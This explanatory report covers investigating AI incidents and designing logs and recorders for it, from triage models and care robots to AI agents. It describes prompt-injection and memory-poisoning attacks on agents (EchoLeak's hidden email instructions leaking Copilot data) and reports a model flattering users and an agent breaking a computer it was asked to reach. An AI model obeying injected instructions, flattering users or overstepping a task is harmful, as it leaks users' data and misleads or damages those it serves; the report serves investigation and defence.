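# Explaining AI System Decisions After an Incident, and Designing Systems for It

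## What does it mean to explain an AI system's decision after an incident?

A post-incident explanation is an evidence-based account of what an AI system did in an event that caused harm, and why. It may come from the engineers who built the system, the hospital or bank that used it, a government safety board, or experts on either side of a lawsuit. Accident investigation predates AI. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Accident Investigation*, date the first national agency for investigating air accidents to 1915 and argue that robots working among people need equally rigorous inquiries. Machine learning makes the work harder because nobody wrote down the rule by which the system decides. Developers train a model on examples, and any rule it follows is encoded in a large set of numbers that investigators cannot interpret just by reading them.

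### The basic terms

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a common starting point for definitions. Its paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which an AI system's "development, use or malfunction" leads, "directly or indirectly", to harm. The harm may be injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. The definition is deliberately broad, so a system that works exactly as its designers intended can still be involved in an incident if someone misuses it.

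An AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead" to such harm. Perset and Aranda count near misses, events that could have led to an incident but did not, as hazards. Near misses deserve attention because serious harm is uncommon. According to Winfield and colleagues, staff in the English National Health Service report over two million safety incidents a year, and about 50,000 of those cause moderate to severe harm or death. Most of what a hospital can learn therefore comes from events that caused less harm or none.

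The OECD wording has not settled how the term "AI incident" is used. The Future Society (2026), a non-profit organisation, reported from the 2025 meeting of its Athens Roundtable that definitions are still inconsistent and unclear. Reporting an incident is also not the same as explaining it. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) propose 29 criteria for a report, seven of them mandatory, but acknowledge that countries may want further guidelines for gathering information about causes.

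A model is the trained program that turns an input into an output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, glossary) defines an AI system as one or more models combined with other components, such as a chat interface, so that people can use them. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. The scaffold is the ordinary code around the model that builds its prompts, runs its tools and filters its outputs. A log is a time-stamped record of a system's inputs, outputs and internal events. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends logging each component separately, so that investigators can tell a fault in the scaffold from a fault in the model.

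Many language models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. A transcript is the full record of one agent run, including its messages, reasoning text and tool calls. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, works with transcripts that run to dozens of pages each. Even a complete transcript covers only the agent's side of events. The AI company Anthropic distinguishes the transcript from the outcome. For example, an agent may end by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

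### Three questions and an invented case

Winfield and colleagues organise an accident inquiry around three questions: what happened, why it happened, and how to prevent something similar. The answers come from different sources, as an invented case shows.

Suppose a hospital's emergency department uses a machine-learning model to rank arriving patients from 1 (immediate treatment) to 5. At 2:10 one night, a 58-year-old man comes in with stomach pain, and the model ranks him 4. He sits in the waiting room for two and a half hours and dies there of internal bleeding.

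To establish what happened, investigators need to know what data the model received, which version was running, what rank it returned, what the nurse saw on the screen and whether the nurse had a chance to overrule it. Suppose the logs show all this. The patient's blood pressure reading had not arrived from the monitor when the software requested a rank, so the software filled the empty field with a normal value. The nurse saw a rank of 4 and no warning.

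Investigators can tell from the logs that the false filled-in value came before the low rank, but not whether it caused the low rank. To find out why the model ranked the man 4, they have to run the same version again with his true blood pressure. If the rank jumps to 1, the false value was a contributing factor, meaning a condition without which the incident would have been less likely or less severe. If the rank stays at 4, the cause lies elsewhere, perhaps in training data with too few patients who were bleeding internally, and the investigators need that data, or at least the developer's own tests.

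Preventing a repeat requires another kind of evidence. Investigators have to count how often the monitors report late and how many other patients the model ranked using a filled-in value. They also have to ask what problems a remedy could cause. For example, software that does not rank patients without a blood pressure reading may hold up the whole queue on a night when the monitors fail. Most of this evidence concerns nights when no patient died, and it comes from other patients' records, maintenance reports and interviews with the night staff.

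### Three kinds of explanation

People who demand an explanation after an incident may want a reconstruction of the incident from records, a causal account of the model's behaviour, or an account of the organisation that deployed the system. All of these differ from the explanation a company gives a customer who asks about an ordinary decision.

A reconstruction sets out the sequence of events, and ordinarily nobody needs one. A patient who asks why the model ranked her 3 already knows the ranking, and neither she nor the hospital disputes what the nurse typed in. After a death, the input, the output and whether the record can be trusted are all in question. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) therefore requires findings that can withstand an outside challenge, which means showing who handled the evidence and that nobody altered it.

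A reconstruction also has to be detailed enough to separate events that look alike. Ezell and colleagues use an example from earlier work on incident databases: the same automated vehicle has two crashes with similar injuries, one triggered by unexpected braking and the other by a misidentified stop sign. A database with coarse categories would record both as collisions with the same technical cause.

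A causal account identifies what made the difference to the model's output. Everyday explanations use some of the same tools, so the contrast here is subtler. Companies often explain a routine decision by listing the features that weighed most, and a patient may be content to hear that age and heart rate counted heavily. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that researchers usually design such techniques to explain a model's behaviour in general settings, not to reconstruct one past event from limited evidence. The investigator of the triage death needs to know whether a different blood pressure value would have changed the dead man's rank in the version that ran that night.

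An investigator can have a good reconstruction of what happened but no causal account. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made the assistant's model reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. (On those facts, EchoLeak is a hazard under the OECD wording, though Ezell and colleagues discuss it as an incident.) Ezell and colleagues observe that the public advisories cover what happened but omit the information needed to determine how and why the agent complied. The model may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's own requests, or it may have recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. These defects probably call for different repairs, and an outsider cannot tell which one occurred without the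 logs, the reasoning text and the documentation of Copilot's defences.

The company that built a system can also struggle to explain its behavior. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users. According to Ezell and colleagues, the company could offer only a hypothesis that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have caused the problem in combination.

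An organisational account covers the people who bought the system, configured it, staffed the department using it, and monitored its performance or failed to. Suppose the triage software used to display a warning whenever a reading was missing, and the department switched the warning off because it appeared forty times a night. An inquiry into a death would almost certainly need to know this, though a patient asking about her own rank would not. Winfield and colleagues describe accidents as happening when weaknesses line up in several layers of defence, from the front line to management and regulators. They also cite research on "moral crumple zones", a name for human operators who take the blame for failures they did not fully control, as the night nurse might here.

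The organisational account may have to cover events long before the incident. Turri (2026), in *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, lists data updates, retraining and even the response to an earlier incident among the points where something can go wrong.

### Preventing a repeat and assigning liability

Safety investigators and lawyers look for different things in the same records. For example, the log shows which night the department switched off its warning. A safety investigator wants to know why that seemed reasonable to competent people, whether other hospitals have done the same, and how many near misses followed. The investigator would also welcome an anonymous account from a nurse. The lawyer for the dead man's family wants to know who switched the warning off and when, whether that person knew about the filled-in values, and whether the warning would have saved this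 patient. The lawyer cares about near misses mainly as proof that the hospital knew of the danger. The safety investigator can recommend fixing a weakness that played no part in the death, whereas a claimant has to show that someone's fault caused a particular loss.

Aviation separated the two kinds of inquiry long ago. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents to determine probable causes and recommend improvements. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), its investigations are fact-finding proceedings with no adverse parties, and their purpose is not to determine anyone's "rights, liabilities, or blame". A manufacturer may lend the board technical staff, but it may not send its lawyers or anyone who also represents claimants or insurers. Under the U.S. Code, nobody may use any part of a board report in a civil action for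 damages over the events it covers. Airlines and hospitals maintain a similar separation internally. Winfield and colleagues explain that it lets staff speak openly because nobody can use their words against them.

When the NTSB's accident report is kept out of court, injured people lose the use of what may be the best account of their own accident. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes one damages case in which a party argued that it had relied only on the report's factual findings. The court struck the report anyway because it contained the board's conclusion on probable cause. The facts can still reach a courtroom in other ways. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) distinguishes that report from the investigator's factual report, which is not barred, and a judge may release a cockpit recording, under a protective order, to a party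 that could not otherwise get a fair trial.

Researchers who write about AI have not settled on one model for investigations. Winfield and colleagues want robot inquiries to follow the aviation model, with learning as their only purpose. Dehghantanha and Homayoun define their field by whether its findings would hold up in court, before a regulator or in a contractual dispute. The disagreement affects who may use the records more than what designers should store, because a log that satisfies a court will also satisfy a safety review. But safety reviews also depend on candid interviews, which may never take place if a court can demand the notes.

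### Evidence that nobody recorded

Incident-driven design means designing a system so that investigators can explain its failures, and changing it based on what past failures showed. For the triage model, this would have meant storing the monitor's reading alongside the value the model received, months before the death. Afterward, it would mean changing how the software handles an empty field. Some designers also add a data recorder, a protected device or program that keeps such records for use after an accident.

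Most of this has to happen before an incident, because much of the evidence is short-lived. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank nine layers of evidence by how quickly they disappear. The contents of the chips that run the model may be gone by the next request. The full text given to a language model, including its standing instructions and any documents the software fetched, usually disappears with the request unless somebody logged it. The main difficulty with logs is often whether they exist at all. The document collections a model consults also change as staff add and remove files.

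The trained model usually persists after an incident, but its provider may update or retire it without notice, and investigators are then testing a different system from the one that did the harm. Even when everything is preserved, many models can give different answers to the same input, so a single rerun that doesn't reproduce the harm proves little.

A legal duty to preserve evidence after an accident can protect what exists, but it cannot restore what nobody recorded beforehand. For example, after a serious accident, the operator of an American aircraft must keep the wreckage and all records of the flight until the NTSB takes custody or releases them.

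Records that did exist may also have been deleted. Ezell and colleagues found that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI both offered approved customers agreements under which the companies stored nothing by default. Logs are costly to store and full of personal information, which are decent reasons to keep them only briefly. Ezell and colleagues suggest only a limited default period, which developers can extend when an investigation needs it. But an extension helps only if someone notices the harm before the records are deleted, and participants at The Future Society's roundtable complained that people detect AI incidents too late.

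## How can designers prepare for the questions an investigator will ask?

Designers have to choose what to record before anyone knows what the accident will be. Winfield and colleagues call risk assessment "the opposite face of accident investigation", and the list of hazards that a safety team draws up before launch can guide that choice.

Designers can list the ways the system could plausibly fail, write down what an investigator would ask about each failure, and work out which data the investigator would need to answer those questions. They can then stage a mock accident to check that the data is sufficient.

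### A care robot that fails to raise the alarm

Winfield and colleagues invented a case that designers can use to prepare for an investigator's questions. Rose, an elderly woman, lives alone with a robot that brings her drinks, reminds her to take her medicine and should call for help if she falls. One day she climbs on a chair to reach a kitchen cupboard, slips and falls. The robot never raises the alarm. A neighbour finds Rose on the floor, and a paramedic sees the robot moving around the flat with no apparent purpose.

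Designers can start with the failures listed in published standards. ISO 13482, the safety standard for personal care robots, covers hazards such as unsafe motion, wrong autonomous decisions and people not noticing the robot. BS 8611, a British guide to ethical risks in robotics, describes 20 more, including deception and loss of privacy, and Winfield and colleagues would add the lack of data logs. These lists are too general to include a missed fall, so designers also have to ask how each function of their own robot could go wrong, including by doing nothing. Omissions are easy to overlook because most logs record what a machine did.

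Designers should collect questions from non-engineers as well as engineers. For *Attention to Context Is What xAI Needs*, Patel (2026) interviewed 26 people, including drivers, pedestrians, legal experts, first responders and AI developers, about crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot disengaged shortly before the car hit a stationary emergency vehicle. They asked what the car had perceived, how it steered and braked, how it warned the driver and disengaged, and how its designers had trained it. A recorder in the car can't capture how the system was trained, so the developer has to keep those records separately.

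For Rose's robot, the first three steps might produce a table like this one.

| Possible failure | What an investigator would ask | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| The robot did not sense the fall | Where was the robot, and were its sensors working? | Position, raw sensor readings, results of sensor self-tests |
| Sensors in the home detected the fall, but the message never arrived | Was the connection working, and which end failed? | Connection status and signal strength, with a separate log on the home's central hub |
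| Rose called out and the robot did not respond | Did the microphone pick up her voice, and did the software recognise the words? | Short audio clips and the recognised text |
| The software had signs of a fall and treated them as harmless | How close did it come to raising the alarm? | The fall score, the threshold, the decision and the software version |
| The robot sent an alert and nobody came | Whom did it alert, and did they acknowledge it? | Time, recipient and acknowledgement of each alert |

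The questions also determine how often to record and how long to keep the data. A fall may take about a second, so a reading every ten seconds could miss it. A connection that started failing yesterday will show up only if the recorder holds more than a day of history.

In the story, the robot's recorder holds 24 hours of data. The log shows that the robot kept losing contact with the hub that relays data from the home's sensors, that its own navigation sensors were producing errors, and that it had asked aloud several times for help with the connection. It contains no record of a fall. Investigators learn from witnesses that Rose had forgotten to put on her alarm bracelet and that a cleaner wiped the robot with disinfectant every week, which had almost certainly damaged its sensors. They could not have explained the bad readings from the log alone, and the cleaner had no reason to think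 the wiping mattered.

The investigators recommend giving the robot a backup mobile connection and sending its connection warnings to a maintenance engineer instead of Rose. A designer who had filled in the second row of the table before launch might have found the same weakness, because the home's sensors and even the bracelet depended on a single hub. Winfield and colleagues invented the log's contents, so their case illustrates how the steps fit together but not how well they work on a real machine.

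### Recorders in aircraft and cars

Aviation has the longest experience of deciding what to record. Flight data recorders were introduced on larger aircraft in 1958, according to *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022). Early recorders stored the time, navigation data and control movements. Modern ones store more than 1,000 parameters, including the autopilot's settings, and typically keep the last 17 to 25 hours.

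Car recorders cover a much shorter period. An event data recorder continuously overwrites a few seconds of readings, such as speed, braking and throttle position, and saves them when a crash exceeds a set threshold or an airbag goes off. In 2006 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, set the standard at two samples a second for the five seconds before a crash, or ten readings of each quantity. A rule that NHTSA (2024) issued on instructions from Congress raises this to ten samples a second for 20 seconds, or 200 readings.

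Carmakers originally had until September 2027 to comply, but in May 2026 NHTSA extended the deadline. Under its *Event Data Recorders* (2026), a quarter of each large manufacturer's recorder-equipped vehicles must meet the new standard from 1 September 2028, and all of them from 1 September 2031. Small manufacturers have until 2032, and companies that alter vehicles or build them in stages have until 2033.

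NHTSA justified the longer recording by citing what investigators had been unable to learn from five seconds of data. At intersections, five seconds captured less than one percent of the total event time, while 20 seconds covers up to 95 percent of the stages of crossing, including a rolling stop or running a red light. The faster sampling is meant to catch brief events, such as a driver hitting the wrong pedal or the anti-lock brakes activating, which could happen in the half-second gap between the old readings.

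These recorders don't show whether a person or a computer was driving. UN Regulation 157 requires a separate device for that. The regulation covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists while a driver stays ready to take over. According to the text from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the negotiations, the car's "data storage system for automated driving" must log:

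- each activation of the system, and each deactivation with its cause (the driver's switch, or an override by steering, accelerator or brake);
- each demand that the driver take over, with one of eight causes, such as a planned event, an absent or unresponsive driver, or a system failure;
- any occasion when the system reduces or suppresses the driver's input;
- the start and end of an emergency manoeuvre, and the start of a minimum risk manoeuvre, which the system performs if nobody takes over;
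- a detected collision, and any event that triggers the ordinary event data recorder;
- a severe failure of the system or the vehicle;
- the start, end or abandonment of a lane change, and the start and end of an intentional lane crossing.

Each entry gives the event, its cause where relevant, the date and the time to the nearest second. Investigators must also be able to identify the software version that was running. Some routine entries, such as the start of a lane change, have to be stored only if something more serious follows, generally within 30 seconds. The data must survive a crash, remain readable without the car's main power supply and be protected against tampering. The recorder must confirm that it is working. The automated system can't switch on without a working recorder, and if the recorder fails during a journey, the system must ask the driver to take over. Designers of other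 AI systems could copy this rule, since it prevents a machine from running for months with a broken log.

*Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, by the British transport research company TRL, explains how such entries help investigators determine who was responsible for driving during an incident and whether the system followed the correct procedure when it had to fall back to a safe state. The entries do not show what the system perceived. For example, a log may record that an emergency manoeuvre began at 14:03:22, but investigators can't tell from that whether the system was responding to a real obstacle.

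Newer rules go further. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving, which also require a data storage system, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). A summary of the *DSSAD guidance document* on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, describes two kinds of record: time-stamped events, and continuous data about the vehicle's motion and sensors around a trigger such as a collision. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that, while the rules were still in draft, experts working on the recorder provisions agreed to make camera images mandatory from seven seconds before a trigger to seven seconds after it.

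A recorder's trigger determines which near misses leave detailed evidence. TRL wants the data to cover near misses as well as collisions, and sudden braking is an obvious sign of a near miss. But OICA and CLEPA, industry associations for carmakers and parts suppliers, object in *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026) that sudden deceleration is too sensitive a trigger for storing such data over several months. Trucks brake hard for many reasons, and false alarms would presumably fill the memory. However, if only collisions trigger the recorder, it will save no detailed data on near misses.

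### The ethical black box

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka argued that robots should carry the equivalent of a flight recorder. They called it "ethical" because they thought deploying a robot without one was irresponsible. In 2022, Winfield, van Maris and colleagues published a draft standard that turns the idea into a file format with three types of record.

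| Type of record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Metadata (one record) | Name, version and serial number of the robot; manufacturer, operator and a responsible person; name and version of the recorder |
| Data about the log (one record) | Number of robot records; date and time of the oldest and newest; where to write the next one |
| Robot data (many records) | The robot's clock; motor commands and actual positions; battery level; touch, infrared, line-following, motion and temperature sensors; sound clips and camera frames; text commands and replies; a decision code with a reason; Wi-Fi status and signal strength; fields the manufacturer defines |

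The suggested default is for a robot's recorder to log motors and short-range sensors every two seconds, camera images every ten seconds or less often, and commands whenever a user gives one. Storing both the motor command and the actual position helps an investigator distinguish a bad decision from a jammed joint. When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so a fault in the recorder cannot change the robot's behavior. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that a robot would break this rule if it consulted its own log to answer a user who asked, "why did you just do that?"

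The draft doesn't fully cover the questions about Rose. Almost every field in the robot data is optional, so a record with little more than times and a checksum would comply. The manufacturer may leave the reason for a decision blank. The draft has no standard field for the robot's position in the home, although a manufacturer could add one. The robot's version number is also optional and appears once for the whole log, so an update halfway through could leave investigators unsure which software made the earlier decisions. A reading every two seconds might also miss the fall. The checksum reveals accidental corruption but offers little protection against deliberate changes, because anyone who edits a record can recalculate it. This is draft 0.1, however, and it was published to invite comments.

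Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) argue in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* that a system should be transparent to its designers, its users and regulators "to the extent and in a manner sufficient for their needs". IEEE 7001, an engineering standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, puts this approach into practice with a scale from 0 to 5 for each of several groups, including accident investigators. For investigators, higher levels require more informative records, up to logs of the system's high-level decisions and the reasons for them. The standard does not prescribe one level for every product, so whoever specifies the system has to choose. The hazard analysis is a sensible basis for that choice, since a robot vacuum cleaner needs a less detailed log than a robot that watches for people falling.

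### Rehearsing the inquiry

Staging a fake accident is a cheap way to find gaps in a log. Winfield, Webb and colleagues staged one involving an exoskeleton, a powered frame that a person wears to help lift loads, in Bristol in February 2024. They describe it in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (2024), which is part of RoboTIPS, a research programme on responsible robotics. Volunteers played the wearer, his co-worker, a second supervisor, a manager and a paramedic, and one of the paper's authors played the manufacturer's expert. Two investigators arrived afterwards, knowing only what type of robot was involved. The lead investigator, Carl Macrae, studies accident investigation but was not a complete outsider, because he had helped write the RoboTIPS framework.

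In the scenario, Paul and Mike argue in a warehouse, and Mike falls and hurts his back. Paul goes back to lifting boxes without waiting for a new supervisor. A box hits him in the face, and his colleagues find him unconscious. The exoskeleton's recorder was designed to store 12 values every second. Six come from the muscle sensors and the control decisions based on them, and six from the position, torque and temperature of the elbows.

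The witnesses disagreed about the second accident. The manager thought Paul was upset and had made a wrong movement. Paul said the exoskeleton had stopped responding and kept him from protecting his face. Every value in the log dropped to zero at the time of the fall, and the investigators concluded with high confidence that the exoskeleton had lost power. The organisers had in fact disconnected it at a safe moment.

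The log was less helpful with the argument. Mike accused Paul of using the exoskeleton's strength to push him, and Paul denied it. The log showed no arm movement at the time, which supported Paul. But an unplanned minor fault kept the muscle-sensor data out of the log, and the investigators could not determine whether Paul had pushed Mike or Mike had tripped. Even complete data might not have settled this, since people can shove each other without using their arms.

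Winfield and colleagues call the zeros "clear and unambiguous evidence" of a power loss, but they also report from the debriefing that a record full of zeros could mean the recorder had failed. The investigators had other evidence, including Paul's account, but the log alone did not rule out a recorder failure. The proposed remedy is a "heartbeat", a regular entry that means only that the robot is on and working. UN rules on EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, already address a related problem in cars by requiring the recorder to state when a sensor has failed.

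The investigators in the rehearsal struggled to interpret the log of muscle-sensor and control data, and asked for software that could plot or replay it. They thought they should have read the log before interviewing the witnesses, because they would have asked more precise questions, but they also warned that a log can be persuasive while showing only part of what happened. They recommended an alarm for failed muscle sensors and a design that cannot freeze under load when the power fails.

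A mock inquiry like this mostly tests the failures that its organisers think of. They knew they would cut the power, but a real accident may involve a failure that nobody listed. Still, the broken muscle sensors were a real surprise, and they led to two of the more useful results: the unresolved question about the push and the recommended alarm.

### Choosing a model that people can follow

Designers can choose an interpretable model, such as a points-based scorecard or a short list of if-then rules. People can follow such a model's reasoning directly, which makes it easier to find out why it produced a given output. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made an influential case for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019).

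Rudin objects that a separate explanation of an opaque model can't be completely faithful to it. If it were, people could use the explanation instead of the model. Some explanations must therefore be wrong, and users may not know which. Rudin also disputes the common belief that interpretable models are less accurate. When the data consists of meaningful variables, such as age and number of previous offences, the difference is often small. One of Rudin's examples is a short list of rules that predicts rearrest from age, sex and criminal history about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in American courts. Rudin concludes that nobody should deploy an opaque model for a high-stakes decision when an interpretable one performs equally well.

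If the hospital in the invented triage case had used a scorecard, investigators could have recalculated the dead man's rank on paper with his true blood pressure. They would still have needed the log to learn that the software had filled in a false value.

The most practical reply is that neural networks are much better with images, sound and free text. Rudin answers that researchers can build interpretability into some of these networks too, for example by making them compare parts of an image with stored examples. In another reply, *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that doctors already use treatments that work for unknown reasons, and that carefully testing accuracy matters more than explanation. That is a reasonable argument for using an opaque system, but it doesn't help an investigator explain why the system failed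 one patient.

Interpretable models may not help everyday users catch mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked volunteers to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing and correcting its large errors, possibly because they had too much information to take in. An investigator may have weeks to study one decision, so the experiment is better evidence about preventing incidents than about explaining them.

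Much of the disagreement is about whether an equally accurate interpretable model exists for a given task, and developers can find out only by trying to build one. They can also combine the two approaches. Rose's robot may need a neural network to recognise a fall on camera, but it could use a few readable rules to determine when to send an alert.

### The costs of recording

Storage in cars is cheap. NHTSA estimated that the longer recordings would cost $0.87 to $2.20 per vehicle. Redesigning the hardware is more difficult. The last 20 seconds of data sit in temporary memory, and if a crash cuts the power, the recorder needs enough reserve electricity to save them. Suppliers told NHTSA that this could require larger capacitors, new circuit boards and perhaps new crash tests. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, replied that the change needed only minor software updates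 and a little more memory. The agency could not estimate how many lives the extra data would save, because investigators' findings affect safety indirectly, through later designs and regulations.

Privacy is a bigger problem for a care robot. To answer every question in the table about Rose, the robot would have to record sound and sensor data, and possibly images, in the home of a frail woman who may have visitors. Car regulators have limited the data that cars collect. Event data recorders in the United States overwrite their data unless there is a crash, and federal law makes the saved data the property of the vehicle's owner or lessee, though others can access it in some cases. Under UN Regulation 157, countries can require that data retrieved together with crash data omit the date, the time and anything that identifies the user or owner. Events are then timed only in seconds before the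 crash, which still lets investigators put them in order. A care robot could similarly keep audio and images in a short loop and save them only after a suspected fall, while storing less sensitive data, such as connection status, for weeks. But if the robot missed a fall, it would overwrite the most useful evidence.

Recording also creates evidence that others can use against the company that built the system. The UN's vehicle experts agreed that liability was not the main purpose of the automated-driving recorder, but GlobalAutoRegs reports that they accepted its use for that. Where no law requires a log, a cautious company lawyer might advise against keeping a detailed one. That advice could backfire, because if the exoskeleton had been working normally when Paul fell, the log would have been the manufacturer's best defence.

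The American rule shows how a recording requirement can discourage recording. It applies only to vehicles that have a recorder, and carmakers warned NHTSA that they might disable the recorders on some models if they could not redesign them in time. The agency gave this warning as one of its reasons for the delay.

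## What should the records of an AI agent contain?

An AI agent needs a different kind of record from a car or a triage model. The invented triage model receives one set of readings and returns one rank, so a hospital can store both and investigators can rerun the model. An agent may take hundreds of steps, each depending on the results of earlier ones.

Ezell and colleagues mention a 2024 case in which the AI researcher Buck Shlegeris asked an agent to connect to another computer on his network and then walked away. The agent modified the system and left the computer unusable. The request and the broken computer explain very little, so investigators would also need the commands the agent ran, the replies it got and whatever it wrote about its plans. In an attack, the request and the result may be even less informative. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Predictable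 Paths* that a malicious instruction can sit in outside data that the agent picks up partway through a task, and may be gone from its working context when the task ends.

### Causes and the records that test them

Ezell and colleagues borrow from the study of human error in fields such as aviation, where analysts trace an accident back through a chain of causes. They sort the possible causes of an agent incident into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors.

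System factors are the parts of an agent that stay the same from one use to the next: the training data and human feedback, the learning methods, the scaffold, and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). A fault in one of these can cause many incidents of the same kind. In May 2025, a change to the system prompt led xAI's chatbot Grok to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

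Contextual factors depend on the task and the setting. The user's instructions may be vague or may conflict with the developer's. A tool may be unavailable, or may give the agent more power than the task requires. Information may be missing, false or planted by an attacker. For example, a customer-service agent might normally base its advice on a customer's past orders, but give generic advice whenever the order database limits the agent's requests.

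Cognitive errors are failures of observation, understanding, decision-making or action. For example, a coding agent adding payments to a website may overlook code that already does part of the job, or misunderstand subscriptions and bill customers only once. It may decide to build its own card form when a safer ready-made one exists, or choose a good plan but leave out error handling. These labels describe the agent's visible behaviour, and Ezell and colleagues do not assume that an agent thinks as a person does.

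The agent's cognitive error is the most immediate cause of the harm, but system and contextual factors produce that error. When an agent is tricked into sending out private data, the causes may include malicious text on a web page and a scaffold that failed to filter it. Listing both is useful because the developer can improve the filter and the deployer can block the site. Some causes fit two categories. For example, a badly chosen training reward is part of the system, but it also encodes the goal of the task. Ezell and colleagues advise analysts to choose whichever category helps them find a remedy.

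Investigators test these possible causes with three kinds of information. Activity logs hold the inputs and outputs of the model and each scaffold component. System documentation and access cover the system's design, its change history and the means to rerun the same version. Tool information covers what each tool could do, what the agent did with it and what state it was in.

| Class | Record | Question it helps answer | Causes it tests |
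|---|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | User's prompt, and the pages or emails the agent read | Was the task unclear, or did outside text contain malicious instructions? | Contextual |
| Activity logs | Inputs and outputs of each scaffold component | Did a filter miss something, or did the code hide an error message from the model? | System |
| Activity logs | Reasoning text, replies and actions | What did the agent overlook, misread or decide? | All three |
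| System documentation and access | Change log | Did a recent update introduce the fault? | System |
| System documentation and access | Exact version, settings and random seed | Can investigators run the same system again? | All three |
| Tool information | Version, permissions, state and errors | Was the tool broken, or more powerful than the task required? | Contextual |

Companies would not have to publish all of this. Ezell and colleagues want an incident report to include the exact model and system version, a description of the tools, and only redacted or non-sensitive parts of the logs. The developer or deployer would keep the complete logs in case investigators ask for them, along with details such as the contents of a shopping cart before, during and after the agent used it. Even complete logs can have gaps; if an agent works through a browser, for example, its screenshots may not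 show that someone accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session.

### What the public record of EchoLeak leaves undecided

Ezell and colleagues apply their framework to EchoLeak, a flaw that let attackers extract confidential data through Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an email with hidden instructions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025 and that the company finished its fix in May. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports a critical severity score of 9.3 and Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild.

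The publicly known system factors include that Copilot's scaffold did not filter out the malicious email or stop the data from leaving. The scaffold's design is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether a filter examined the email and passed it or the email never reached a filter. Investigators could tell which happened from a log of the filter's inputs and outputs.

The contextual factor was a malicious email in an inbox that Copilot could read. It is unclear which other wordings would have worked. To find out, investigators would need the email and the prompts the scaffold built from it, so that they could vary the wording and run the system again. The prompts would also show, for instance, whether the scaffold had marked the text as coming from an outsider.

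The cognitive error is the hardest to identify because it depends on whether the model recognised the hidden commands as malicious. The model's reasoning text is the most direct evidence, though it does not always match how the model reached its output. Investigators would also want the change log for Microsoft's fix, to see whether the company repaired the general weakness or only blocked the route the researchers found.

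A customer who suffered a similar attack today would have some of this evidence. According to Microsoft, Copilot's audit log records every file or email that Copilot accessed, whether the software detected an injected instruction in it, the model's version and an identifier for each message. An investigator could establish that Copilot had read the malicious email and which confidential files it opened in the same exchange. But Microsoft lists no field for reasoning text. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* explains that Microsoft chose to log only metadata, not the wording of prompts, so investigators have to collect the prompts through a separate legal-discovery tool. If the log shows no detection, the email may have been harmless or the detector may have missed an injected instruction.

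The list of files has also been unreliable. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes a gap in what the log captured about files on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service. Microsoft fixed the gap in August 2025.

### Memory, delegation and autonomy

Pustozerova and colleagues concentrate on attacks against agents, and they ask for several records that Ezell and colleagues do not emphasise.

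The records should include a history of the agent's memory. Suppose an attacker plants a false bank account number in an agent's stored notes in March, and the agent sends a payment to that account in June. The June transcript shows the agent reading the number but not how it got into the notes. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore want a record of every read and write, the origin of any outside data, and either a version number or a full copy of the memory.

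Investigators also need the full chain of delegation so they can trace an action back to whoever started it. A person may give a task to one agent, which passes part of it to another, which then calls a tool. The records should show which identity each agent used, because an agent with its user's permissions can reach different data from an agent with its own account. When several agents work together, investigators also need the messages between them, since the combination may cause harm even if every component works as expected.

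One proposal is to record both how much autonomy the agent's design allowed and how much the agent exercised during the incident. If an agent writes code that exposes private data, it matters whether a person approved that code or had authorised the agent to run anything it wrote. The records would also list both the tools the agent could access and the tools it used, because an agent may have access to twenty and use two.

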